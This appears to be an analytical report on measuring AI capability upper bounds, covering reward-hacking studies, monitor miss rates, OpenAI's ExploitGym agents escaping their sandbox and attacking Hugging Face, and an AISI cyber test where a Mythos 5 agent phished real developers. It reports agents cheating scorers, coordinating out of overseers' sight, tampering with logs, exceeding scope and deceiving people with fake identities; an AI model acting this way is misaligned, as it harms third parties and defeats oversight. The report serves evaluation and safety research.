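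When one expected value had been changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of short programming problems. On short problems with contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% when the prompt told it to stop and point out flawed tests. In the software projects, letting the agent hand a faulty task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

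Later experiments suggest that instructions are a less dependable remedy. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1% of final submissions as reward hacking. Adding a rule about valid methods to the prompt lowered the rate by only about six percentage points, and one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacked more often with the rule.

Zhong and colleagues also found that stronger models generally cheated more, but AISI did not. Later results are closer to AISI's. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of its tasks and never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan reported cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than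 Rivals*).

Evidence conflicts on whether models cheat more on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, but *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that hacking mostly increased with difficulty in puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. The effort required to cheat may explain the difference. In a large software project, an agent has to understand much of the code before it can fake a solution, so harder tasks are also harder to cheat on. If a puzzle's answer is stored in a file, reading it takes the same effort however hard the puzzle is. Capture-the-flag tasks resemble the puzzles in this respect, since copying a published flag is equally easy for an expert-level challenge. If agents do cheat most on the hardest challenges, discarding the flagged runs would leave the same gap in the evidence that METR found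 with Sol.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that the alterations meant to make software tasks impossible had also broken the test files in 54 of 348 tasks of one type and 66 of 348 of the other. It is unclear which way this biases the cheating rates, because some broken files may have made every shortcut fail, while others may have led an agent to repair the file and be counted as cheating. The basic design has nevertheless stayed in use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) applied it in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, some working with planted teammates.

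### What detection errors do to a score

AISI tried asking the models about their cheating, which would be the simplest way to detect it. The models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. News reports of this result differ. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* says the models often admitted to cheating, while The Next Web says most of them refused to admit they had done anything wrong. Both can be true, because a model can describe an action accurately and still maintain that the rules allowed it. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. A reviewer can use an admission to find a suspect step but can't rely on a denial to clear a run. The models' written reasoning often did not reveal the cheating either.

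An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so Zhong and colleagues could measure how much cheating a monitor misses. Two Claude models from 2025, used as monitors, caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65% in the larger software projects. In one missed case, an agent made the software prefer outdated settings, as the altered test required, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this was for compatibility with older versions.

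Monitors make errors in both directions. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which it passes 18 honestly and 12 by a shortcut and fails the other 70. The raw score is 30, and a perfect monitor would reduce it to 18. The actual monitor misses 2 of the shortcuts, which still count as passes. It also wrongly flags 3 of the honest passes, which now count as failures. The corrected score is

18 − 3 + 2 = 17

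The measured score is close to the true 18 only because the errors nearly cancel out. A missed shortcut inflates the score, and a false flag lowers it by discounting an honest pass. Evaluators can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A strict monitor that caught every shortcut but flagged 8 honest passes would give a score of 10, and a lenient one that flagged no honest passes but missed 8 shortcuts would give 26. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three models each rate their confidence that a run involved cheating, from 1 to 10. CAISI reports detections with an average rating of at least 5. Raising that cut-off would produce fewer false flags and more misses.

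It also matters which tasks the errors affect. If the 3 wrongly flagged runs were the agent's only passes on the hardest tasks, the corrected results would show no success at that level, and an evaluator might mistake this for the limit of the agent's capability. For an upper bound, wrongly flagging a run is more dangerous than missing a shortcut, since a missed shortcut only makes the model look more capable than it is.

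Even a perfect count of honest passes gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, as it did for Sol. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show that a model's ability can be far above that bound. With no rule against cheating, it passed 19 of the 23 challenges, but only 8 of them cleanly. When the prompt told it to solve them legitimately, it passed 20, all of them cleanly according to dreadnode's reviewers. At most 3 of the 11 challenges on which it had cheated were therefore too hard for it, and treating 8 as its limit would have understated the number it could solve by a factor of two and a half.

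The pattern holds across the 21 models with usable results under both conditions. The rule cut cheated passes from 75 to 30 and raised clean passes from 130 to 174, so the total barely changed. Many of the models had evidently been cheating on challenges they could solve without cheating. They may have remembered some answers, since the challenges come from public competitions held between 2022 and 2024, but that would not explain why the rule had such a large effect.

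Without a rule, 89 of the 296 failed runs also included an attempt to cheat. Under the stricter warning, Opus 4.8 passed only 14 challenges, all without cheating. The drop may be chance, since each challenge was run only once. But the warning also forbade reading flag files directly, which is the last step of many legitimate attacks, so it may have lowered the score. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* cautions that overly restrictive rules can hide what a model could do in a realistic setting.

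### Whether undetected cheating inflated AISI's results

AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, its reported results contain no undetected cheating. Outsiders cannot check this without the transcripts, but they can ask how likely the review is to catch cheating.

The count should be fairly accurate for capture-the-flag tasks. Only passes can inflate a score, and every pass depends on a specific string, the flag. A reviewer can find where the flag first appears in the log and read what the agent did just before. If the log is complete, it will show when the agent copied the flag from a website or from the scoring software. A flag that appears with no apparent source suggests that the model had memorised it.

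CAISI's experience is less reassuring. It found its examples by searching old logs with a new tool, so some of the cheating had previously gone unnoticed. It also learned late that someone had left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, where agents had found it. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their monitor tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. Their runs averaged 3.7 million tokens, and AISI has allowed up to 50 million on its harder tasks.

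AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had already spotted, so the test gives little idea of how well the monitor catches cheating that people tend to overlook. The post does not give the miss rate. If the monitor caught only 42 to 65% of cases, as the older monitors did in large software projects, and raised no false alarms, Sol's 12.6% would correspond to a true rate of roughly 19 to 30%. Many of the missed attempts would have failed anyway, and hand review would catch some of the rest. AISI expects these methods to become less effective as models improve. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls that AISI had added by October in response to a separate incident in late July.

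Large undetected inflation of AISI's capture-the-flag scores seems unlikely, though a small amount is quite possible. The scores are therefore reasonably safe as lower bounds but not as upper bounds, because AISI's assurance covers only passes that should have been failures. A review designed to prevent inflation will tend to reject doubtful passes, some of which may be honest. To support an upper bound, AISI would also have to report two figures missing from its July post: how often it rejects honest passes, and what the models achieve when it closes the shortcuts and reruns the flagged tasks.

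## OpenAI's hacking tests and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym found a way to communicate, got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

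The intrusion was a serious security failure. It was also a measurement failure that weakened all five premises on which an upper bound depends.

### What ExploitGym was meant to measure

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working attack, called an exploit, that retrieves a flag from the machine running the program. According to the instructions, only the specified flaw counts and any other approach will fail.

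In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it uses the benchmark to estimate a model's maximum hacking ability and decide what safeguards the model needs. It therefore ran the tests without its usual cyber classifiers. It also gave the agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow. Both choices are standard ways to satisfy the Effort premise.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

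The scoring was less strict than the instructions implied. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the benchmark checked only whether an agent submitted the right flag, not how the agent got it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had a way to produce the right flag for any task without attacking the target. Any of them could have used it to pass, even on a task that was impossible to solve as intended.

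The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify a flag obtained by other means. This mistaken expectation held them back. OpenAI had never turned on that check, yet much of the agents' later work was an attempt to get past it. Had they known it was off, the benchmark might have produced many false passes. Some may have occurred anyway, because METR did not look closely at the agents' final submissions.

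### From the first notes to the intrusion

The agents' communication had begun during training. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note asking for the file. The note was on the internal server from which OpenAI's agents installed software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents were using the server to get onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

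On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the benchmark and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the agents' messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

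The June alert should also have made staff distrust any test score that treated the runs as separate, because they then knew that agents were passing notes.

On 8 July, agents started a new message board on the rebuilt server and reached the internet again. Two days later, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. On 11 July, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped abruptly early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

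Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face blamed an autonomous agent system but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests only on 20 July, after another alert the day before, so for a week it did not know that its agents were responsible. It announced the link on 21 July.

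### Tasks that no model had solved

After the incident, OpenAI checked its records and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Unlike the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, those in ExploitGym seem to be accidental, because it is often hard to tell whether a security flaw can be exploited. If it can't be, an agent's failure on the task is no evidence about its ability.

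Suppose a model solves 629 of the 898 tasks, or 70%. If the 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, the model has solved about 90% of the 700 possible ones, and nearly three-quarters of its 269 failures are on impossible tasks. No model could then score above 78% without cheating, so a score of 70% would be close to the maximum, even though it seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

But nobody has shown that all 198 tasks are impossible. If half of them are possible but very hard, the same model has solved 79% of the possible tasks. The very hard tasks matter most for an upper bound because a more dangerous model would first outperform today's models on them. An evaluator who dropped all 198 from the score would lose that evidence, just as METR lost evidence when it discarded Sol's cheating runs.

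The number of impossible tasks could also be higher than 198. METR reports an estimate from the ExploitGym team that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that models had solved 700. One possible explanation is that some of those solutions did not use the specified flaw, and OpenAI's scoring accepted them because the flag was correct. In that case, the benchmark contains false passes, which raise the score, as well as meaningless failures, which lower it.

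To resolve this, someone would have to establish whether each task has a solution. The most convincing proof is a working exploit that uses the specified flaw. For the hardest tasks, getting that proof means paying an expert to attempt the same task, which may be impossible.

### What the failing agents could do

An agent fails an ExploitGym task if it doesn't capture its flag, regardless of what else it does. Yet agents stuck on these tasks took part in a successful attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they found previously unknown flaws in commercial software, ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one such process to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of linked machines) in under 13 hours.

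The intrusion did not affect the models' scores, but it was stronger evidence of their capability than the benchmark, because a successful attack on a company's live systems sets a lower bound on what the models can do under real conditions.

Experts disagree about how high the bound is. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts think the incident put OpenAI's models at a "critical" level of hacking capability. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes more cautious opinions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thought the agents had not invented a wholly new way of hacking, but he was struck by how they combined several flaws and kept going. The agents also used credentials that users had left exposed. These points make the attack less extraordinary but no less dangerous, since many real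 break-ins begin with a stolen password.

Whether the attack reached a "critical" level depends on how a safety framework defines one. But OpenAI would have been wrong to cite the agents' failures on ExploitGym as evidence that its models were below that level. The benchmark tests one part of an attack, turning a known flaw in a single program into an exploit. The agents at Hugging Face also had to find credentials, keep their access and move from one machine to another. A model could be mediocre at exploiting known flaws but very good at these other skills, so the Coverage premise fails.

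OpenAI learned about these abilities only because the agents could get out of its sandbox. If they couldn't, they would have failed the same impossible tasks, and nobody would have seen what they could do to a company's network. Better containment is necessary for safety, but it doesn't make a failing score more informative.

### Why a single-agent test does not bound a group

METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. Some of the group's experiments were impossible for a lone agent. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can never find out how that answer is scored. In a group, one agent can submit while the others watch for the result.

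Agents near the end of their budgets also took on trials likely to ruin their own tasks, and the rest of the group used what they learned. Other agents specialised. One with a large budget took over the notes of an agent that was running out of budget, then assigned work to many of the others. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

The claim about lone agents is based on informed judgement rather than measurement. METR acknowledges that it did not run experiments to find out how hard the milestones were, and that it could not tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR also had to delegate most of its reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose summaries may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

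Simple arithmetic also shows how a group could do far better than its members. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an agent has a 30% chance of managing each one. A lone agent has to manage all four, so its chance of success is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Now suppose ten agents work together, each tries every step once, and whoever manages a step passes the result to the rest. The group gets through a step unless all ten fail at it. With n agents, k steps and a chance s of managing each step, the probabilities are

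n separate agents, at least one success: 1 − (1 − s^k)^n

n agents that share results: (1 − (1 − s)^n)^k

| Attackers | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.8% |
| Ten separate agents | 8% |
| Ten agents that share results | 89% |

An evaluator who tested this model with 60 single-agent runs would have a 61% chance of seeing no success at all. If all 60 runs failed, the rule of three would correctly put a single agent's success rate below about 5%. A careful evaluator might then allow for ten attempts at 5% each and estimate the group's chance of success at 40%, but even that is less than half the real chance.

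The example assumes that agents fail independently, which favors the group. Copies of one model may all get stuck at the same step, and then sharing doesn't help them. Coordination also takes time, and METR saw agents overwrite each other's work and get into conflicts. Evaluators have to test groups to find out how much a particular model gains from working in one.

OpenAI expects real attackers to deliberately use groups of agents like this one. If OpenAI is right, a test of isolated agents doesn't meet the Conditions premise, no matter how large each agent's budget is.

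### How much sixty connected failures prove

Contact between agents also makes single-agent statistics less reliable, because the rule of three requires independent runs. Agents that read the same board may all follow the same bad lead or abandon their tasks to help with something else. On 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours quickly joined the attack.

A standard correction for grouped data converts connected runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

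effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs in the same group. A correlation of 0 means the results are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means all the runs in a group pass or fail together.

Suppose a model fails 60 runs in three groups of 20, and the correlation within each group is 0.5. The denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, so the 60 failures are equivalent to about 5.7 independent ones. The 95% upper limit on the success rate rises from about 5% to about 41%.

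| Correlation within groups of 20 | Effective number of runs | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 41% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

Even a weak correlation between runs more than doubles the limit. If all 60 runs fail, the evaluator can't estimate the correlation from the results, because they don't vary. The evaluator has to judge from other evidence how closely the runs were connected, and OpenAI did not understand how much contact its agents had with each other until after the attack.

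The 1,200 agents on the board were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so most ExploitGym runs may have been properly separate. But contact between agents was concentrated on the 198 tasks that no model had solved. An evaluator would look for a limit on capability in these tasks, and the failures on them are the least independent.

Contact between agents can also raise scores. METR found that some agents with the same task formed teams, and a few of these teams looked for the intended solution. A pass by such a team is evidence about the team and doesn't show that one agent could have solved the task alone, so it doesn't support a lower bound on a single agent's capability either.

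The dependence also extended from one test to another. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different internal model recovered material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator rights. The research model had gone through part of its training while the earlier message board was in use, and OpenAI thinks this made it more likely to set up another. An evaluator who wants independent runs must therefore also check what earlier runs left behind and what the model learned in training.

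### Larger budgets and the production harness

OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had a higher reasoning effort, which let them work on their task for longer. With more time, an agent with an impossible task can try the intended route, fail, and start exploring its surroundings before it reaches its limit.

Evaluators need generous budgets to satisfy the Effort premise, but in ExploitGym those budgets came with more of the behaviour that made the results hard to interpret. Smaller budgets would make the results easier to interpret, but failures would then be weaker evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

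The harness made a larger difference. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) of a public product instead of the sparse prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. It isn't clear which product was involved, because the report names the ChatGPT harness in one place and Codex in another.

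This finding is about propensity. The system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds but leaves its weights, and the skills stored in them, unchanged. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the prompt. To learn whether the production harness also reduced the model's capability, OpenAI would have to tell the model to attack a safe copy of the infrastructure and see whether it still succeeded.

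The finding is good news for people who use the products, but even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when many agents are running. If agents attacked outside systems in one of every 20 runs under the research prompt, they would do so in one of every 2,000 under the production prompt, or about five times in 10,000 runs.

A better harness might also make the benchmark more accurate. In dreadnode's tests, a plain rule against cheating raised the number of challenges that models solved cleanly. The production prompt could have a similar effect on ExploitGym if agents used their budgets on the exploit instead of the surrounding servers. It could also lower the scores if agents became too cautious to try legitimate attacks. OpenAI reports that attacks on infrastructure fell, but not whether the scores changed.

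### Whether the records are accurate

METR and OpenAI could reconstruct the incident only from logs, which the agents had tried to tamper with. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, always in small and obvious tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs. But METR got its transcripts from OpenAI and guesses that any model checking for the intended flaw would have read transcripts like these. If that guess is right, the two statements conflict. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, so it did not address whether the statements conflict.

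The alterations METR found were too small to change anyone's view of the incident, but it could not rule out subtler ones, which would be harder to notice. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity for technical reasons, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. That is enough to describe an attack involving hundreds of agents. An upper bound on capability requires more complete and reliable records, because the few missing or altered passages might include a success that exceeds the bound.

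METR's reliance on Sol is another weakness, because instances of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch Sol lying but concedes that it might have missed a lie. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for human researchers to read in six days, so the realistic alternative was to read far fewer.

### A containment failure or misaligned behaviour

OpenAI's description of the event changed. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it a "security incident during model evaluation". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still mentioned the reduced safeguards, but added that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

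Several experts quoted in Scientific American focused on containment. Woodward denied that the agents had gone rogue, because OpenAI had given them a task and they had cheated to complete it. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, called this kind of testing "totally normal" but thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the environment was poorly sandboxed and monitored. OpenAI's report largely supports this view. In it, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

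Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed that the agents had simply done what they were told, arguing that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to solve the task. METR's findings support him. The agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope, and one wrote that "the user only authorizes target server". A few declined to take particular steps, and at least one refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which one did.

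The two accounts are compatible. Missing safeguards explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they attacked a third party. OpenAI points to training to explain the attack. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the research model, and that the model had sometimes been rewarded for getting around the limits of its environment.

The evidence on behaviour suggests that the incident was more than a failure of containment, and that a stronger sandbox would not be enough to make the scores trustworthy again. In a sealed environment, the same agents would probably still have spent their budgets on the scorer, and their failures would still have been poor evidence of what they could do.

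OpenAI calls the event an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The scale of the attack was unusual, but these conditions were much less so. 22% of the benchmark's tasks had not been solved by any model, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

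OpenAI says the agents wanted solutions to their tasks from Hugging Face, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these labels in detail and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

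METR's account better fits what happened in July. The agents could already produce the right flag for any task, and many had concluded that their own task was impossible, so a stolen answer key would have helped them little. OpenAI's account fits what happened in May, when agents were searching for missing files.

The right safeguards depend on which explanation is correct. If agents mainly try to obtain solutions, keeping the answers well away from the test would remove much of the incentive. If they mainly try to influence the scorer, evaluators would also have to protect the scoring system and give agents a way to report that a task is impossible. METR could not test either explanation on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

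## The UK institute's cyber ranges with internet access

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find their own way online. AISI's test began on 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, across 10 of 122 runs, in which agents used this access to target people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. No agent broke out of its sandbox, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented this. The only barrier that would have worked was one between the agents and the internet, which AISI had chosen not to impose because real attackers also have internet access.

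### The test and the alert

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, which it calls DL-v1, with a new and harder one, DL-v2. Both are versions of a range called Doing Life, according to Chaos Labs' blog post *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. The agents had to break into three connected networks and retrieve a flag. AISI tested seven models and ran each agent in a virtual machine isolated from its other systems. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

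According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute started building ranges like these because capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring that defends a real network. One of AISI's earlier ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which may be one reason AISI wanted harder ranges.

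On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

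AISI stresses that the public cannot get the models in the form it tested. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives invited security organisations Claude Mythos 5, the model behind most of the activity, without the classifiers in the public version. For those users, the test was closer to real conditions than AISI's caveat suggests.

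### Counting runs instead of actions

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine runs, and Sol's in one.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
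| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better for small counts than the usual margin of error:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of affected runs, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Mythos 5, the true rate could be anywhere from one run in nine to one in three.

If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this wide between Mythos 5 and Sol only about 2% of the time. But they were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent left the credentials for a GitHub account in a public place, and agents in other runs found them, took over the account and used it to exchange messages. Sol's only affected run depended partly on this leak, since OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol's agent reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had exposed. Some of the nine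 Mythos 5 runs may also have depended on each other. The comparison also assumes that the two models got a similar mix of ranges and prompts.

Virtual machines kept the agents apart inside AISI's systems, but the agents could still communicate through a public website. This undermined the Records premise in the same way as OpenAI's message board, and here it connected models from two rival companies. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, one agent asked the others to share any solutions they found. If one had posted a solution, a later model's pass would have shown only that it could follow instructions.

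The number of actions is a worse measure than the number of runs. AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which summarises AISI's technical report, seven of them occurred in the most serious run. If that count is right, leaving out this run would cut Mythos 5's rate from 0.40 actions per run to 0.24, while the share of affected runs would fall only from 21% to 19%.

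It is also unclear where one action ends and the next begins. Chaos Labs reports that another Mythos 5 agent created 145 code repositories on GitHub, which a reviewer could list as one action or as 145.

### The pressure on a software maintainer

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to the technical report's timeline, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent could not find a way into the range, so it searched GitHub for words related to the fictional setting. It found a real project with one of those words in its name, and a developer whose email address matched a record inside the range. Both matches were coincidences, but the agent concluded that the two developers were part of the exercise and that getting its code into their software would lead it to the target.

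The agent then proposed a bug fix containing hidden malware. It created a second identity to vouch for the first and wrote to the developers under false names to get the change approved. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, identifies the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas.

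When Demir warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then altered the code's history and claimed that the malicious part was an accidental leftover. It also used its second identity to post a supporting comment, timed to look like independent feedback. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the project's developer closed the request.

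AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that the difference between failure and success was small in several cases. A suspicious user tested the agent's code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. According to Chaos Labs, earlier versions of the malware could have compromised anyone who ran them after a merge, but the final version relied on an address that existed only inside the range.

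The run sets a lower bound on Mythos 5's ability to deceive people. The model kept up a deception under several identities, adapted when somebody caught it, and made a person who was right less confident. The run does not show that the model can succeed at a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target depends on, because the model failed to get its code approved and had chosen the wrong target.

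The run is much weaker evidence about what AISI set out to measure, because the flag was inside the range and no outside developer could have led the agent to it. According to the reader's comment on Schneier's post, Mythos 5 captured the flag in none of its affected runs. Those runs count as failures, but the agent had used at least part of its budget on a route that could not have led to the flag.

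The plan failed partly because of the agent, since a skilled attacker would have checked whether the developers had any connection with the target. It also failed because the range lacks a feature of real companies, which depend on software that outsiders maintain. Against a real company, the same plan would at least have had a possible route. The range therefore does not meet the Coverage premise for attacks of this kind.

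### Whether the scope was clear

AISI meant the agents to attack only the range. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But the prompt didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet, and it didn't rule out social engineering (manipulating people). The reader's comment also quotes an instruction in AISI's system prompt that told agents not to give up if their first approach failed.

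Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, said in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the agents had gone "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" without breaking an explicit prohibition. Both points seem right. Permission to attack three named networks does not extend to other targets, and the definition of cheating that AISI had published on 21 July covers out-of-scope shortcuts even where no rule forbids them.

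The missing rule still matters for predicting what these models will do elsewhere. In dreadnode's tests, a plain rule cut attempted cheating by almost half. AISI had not thought a rule against such behaviour was necessary, because the models had been through alignment training. Schneier doubts that any wording could cover every case, since scope depends on context that the models do not grasp. AISI could test how much a rule helps by repeating the runs with one, provided that the agents could no longer reach real people.

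SC Media reports that AISI also gave some agents on DL-v2 the instructions for DL-v1, which, according to Chaos Labs, marked the intended entry point as out of scope. An agent that believed its prompt would conclude that it could not win within the rules, like an agent on an impossible task in ImpossibleBench. AISI thinks the wrong instructions may have pushed the agents towards more transgressive methods, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents with the correct instructions behaved the same way.

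Digital Health Insights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026) adds that AISI could not confirm that the faulty prompt had increased the behaviour. With so few runs, even a large effect would be hard to detect. If, hypothetically, 21 of Mythos 5's 43 runs had the faulty prompt and 6 of them were affected, compared with 3 of the 22 with the correct prompt, the rate would have doubled from 14% to 29%. Chance alone would produce a difference that large more than a quarter of the time.

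The mistake also made the comparison between the two ranges less reliable. Agents with the wrong prompt had an extra reason to fail on DL-v2, which would make that range look harder than it is. If a later model did well with the correct prompt, evaluators might mistake the effect of the correction for a large gain in capability.

### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

AISI could not establish whether the agent in the most serious run knew that it was deceiving real people. The agent reasoned, in a passage that iTnews quotes, that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it appears to have taken the developers for part of the exercise. These beliefs are compatible, because an exercise could use a real website and fictional people. The agent was right that it was in a test and that the internet was real.

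AISI's evidence on this point is limited because it had only a summary of Mythos 5's reasoning, written by a smaller Anthropic model. The Record reports that the smaller model once refused to continue, wrote that it would not help with plans involving social engineering, and then resumed. AISI took the refusal as evidence that the agent's reasoning was deceptive. That seems fair, but the agent's actions had already shown this, and the refusal does not indicate whether the agent believed its victims existed.

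Whether the agent believed the people it deceived were fictional matters for judging its propensity to deceive. An agent that deceives only people it takes to be fictional is less dangerous in ordinary use than one that will deceive anybody. The agent's belief matters little for judging its capability, since it used the same skills either way. A criminal with access to the model could also tell it that the victims were fictional.

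### What internet access adds to an upper bound

AISI gives two reasons for allowing internet access: the agents needed to download tools, and a capable human attacker would be online. These reasons call for different designs, because an agent can get its tools from a few approved sites, while an attacker can also look up newly published flaws, rent servers and write to a company's staff. If an agent fails without these advantages, its failure is evidence only of a limit on what it can do offline.

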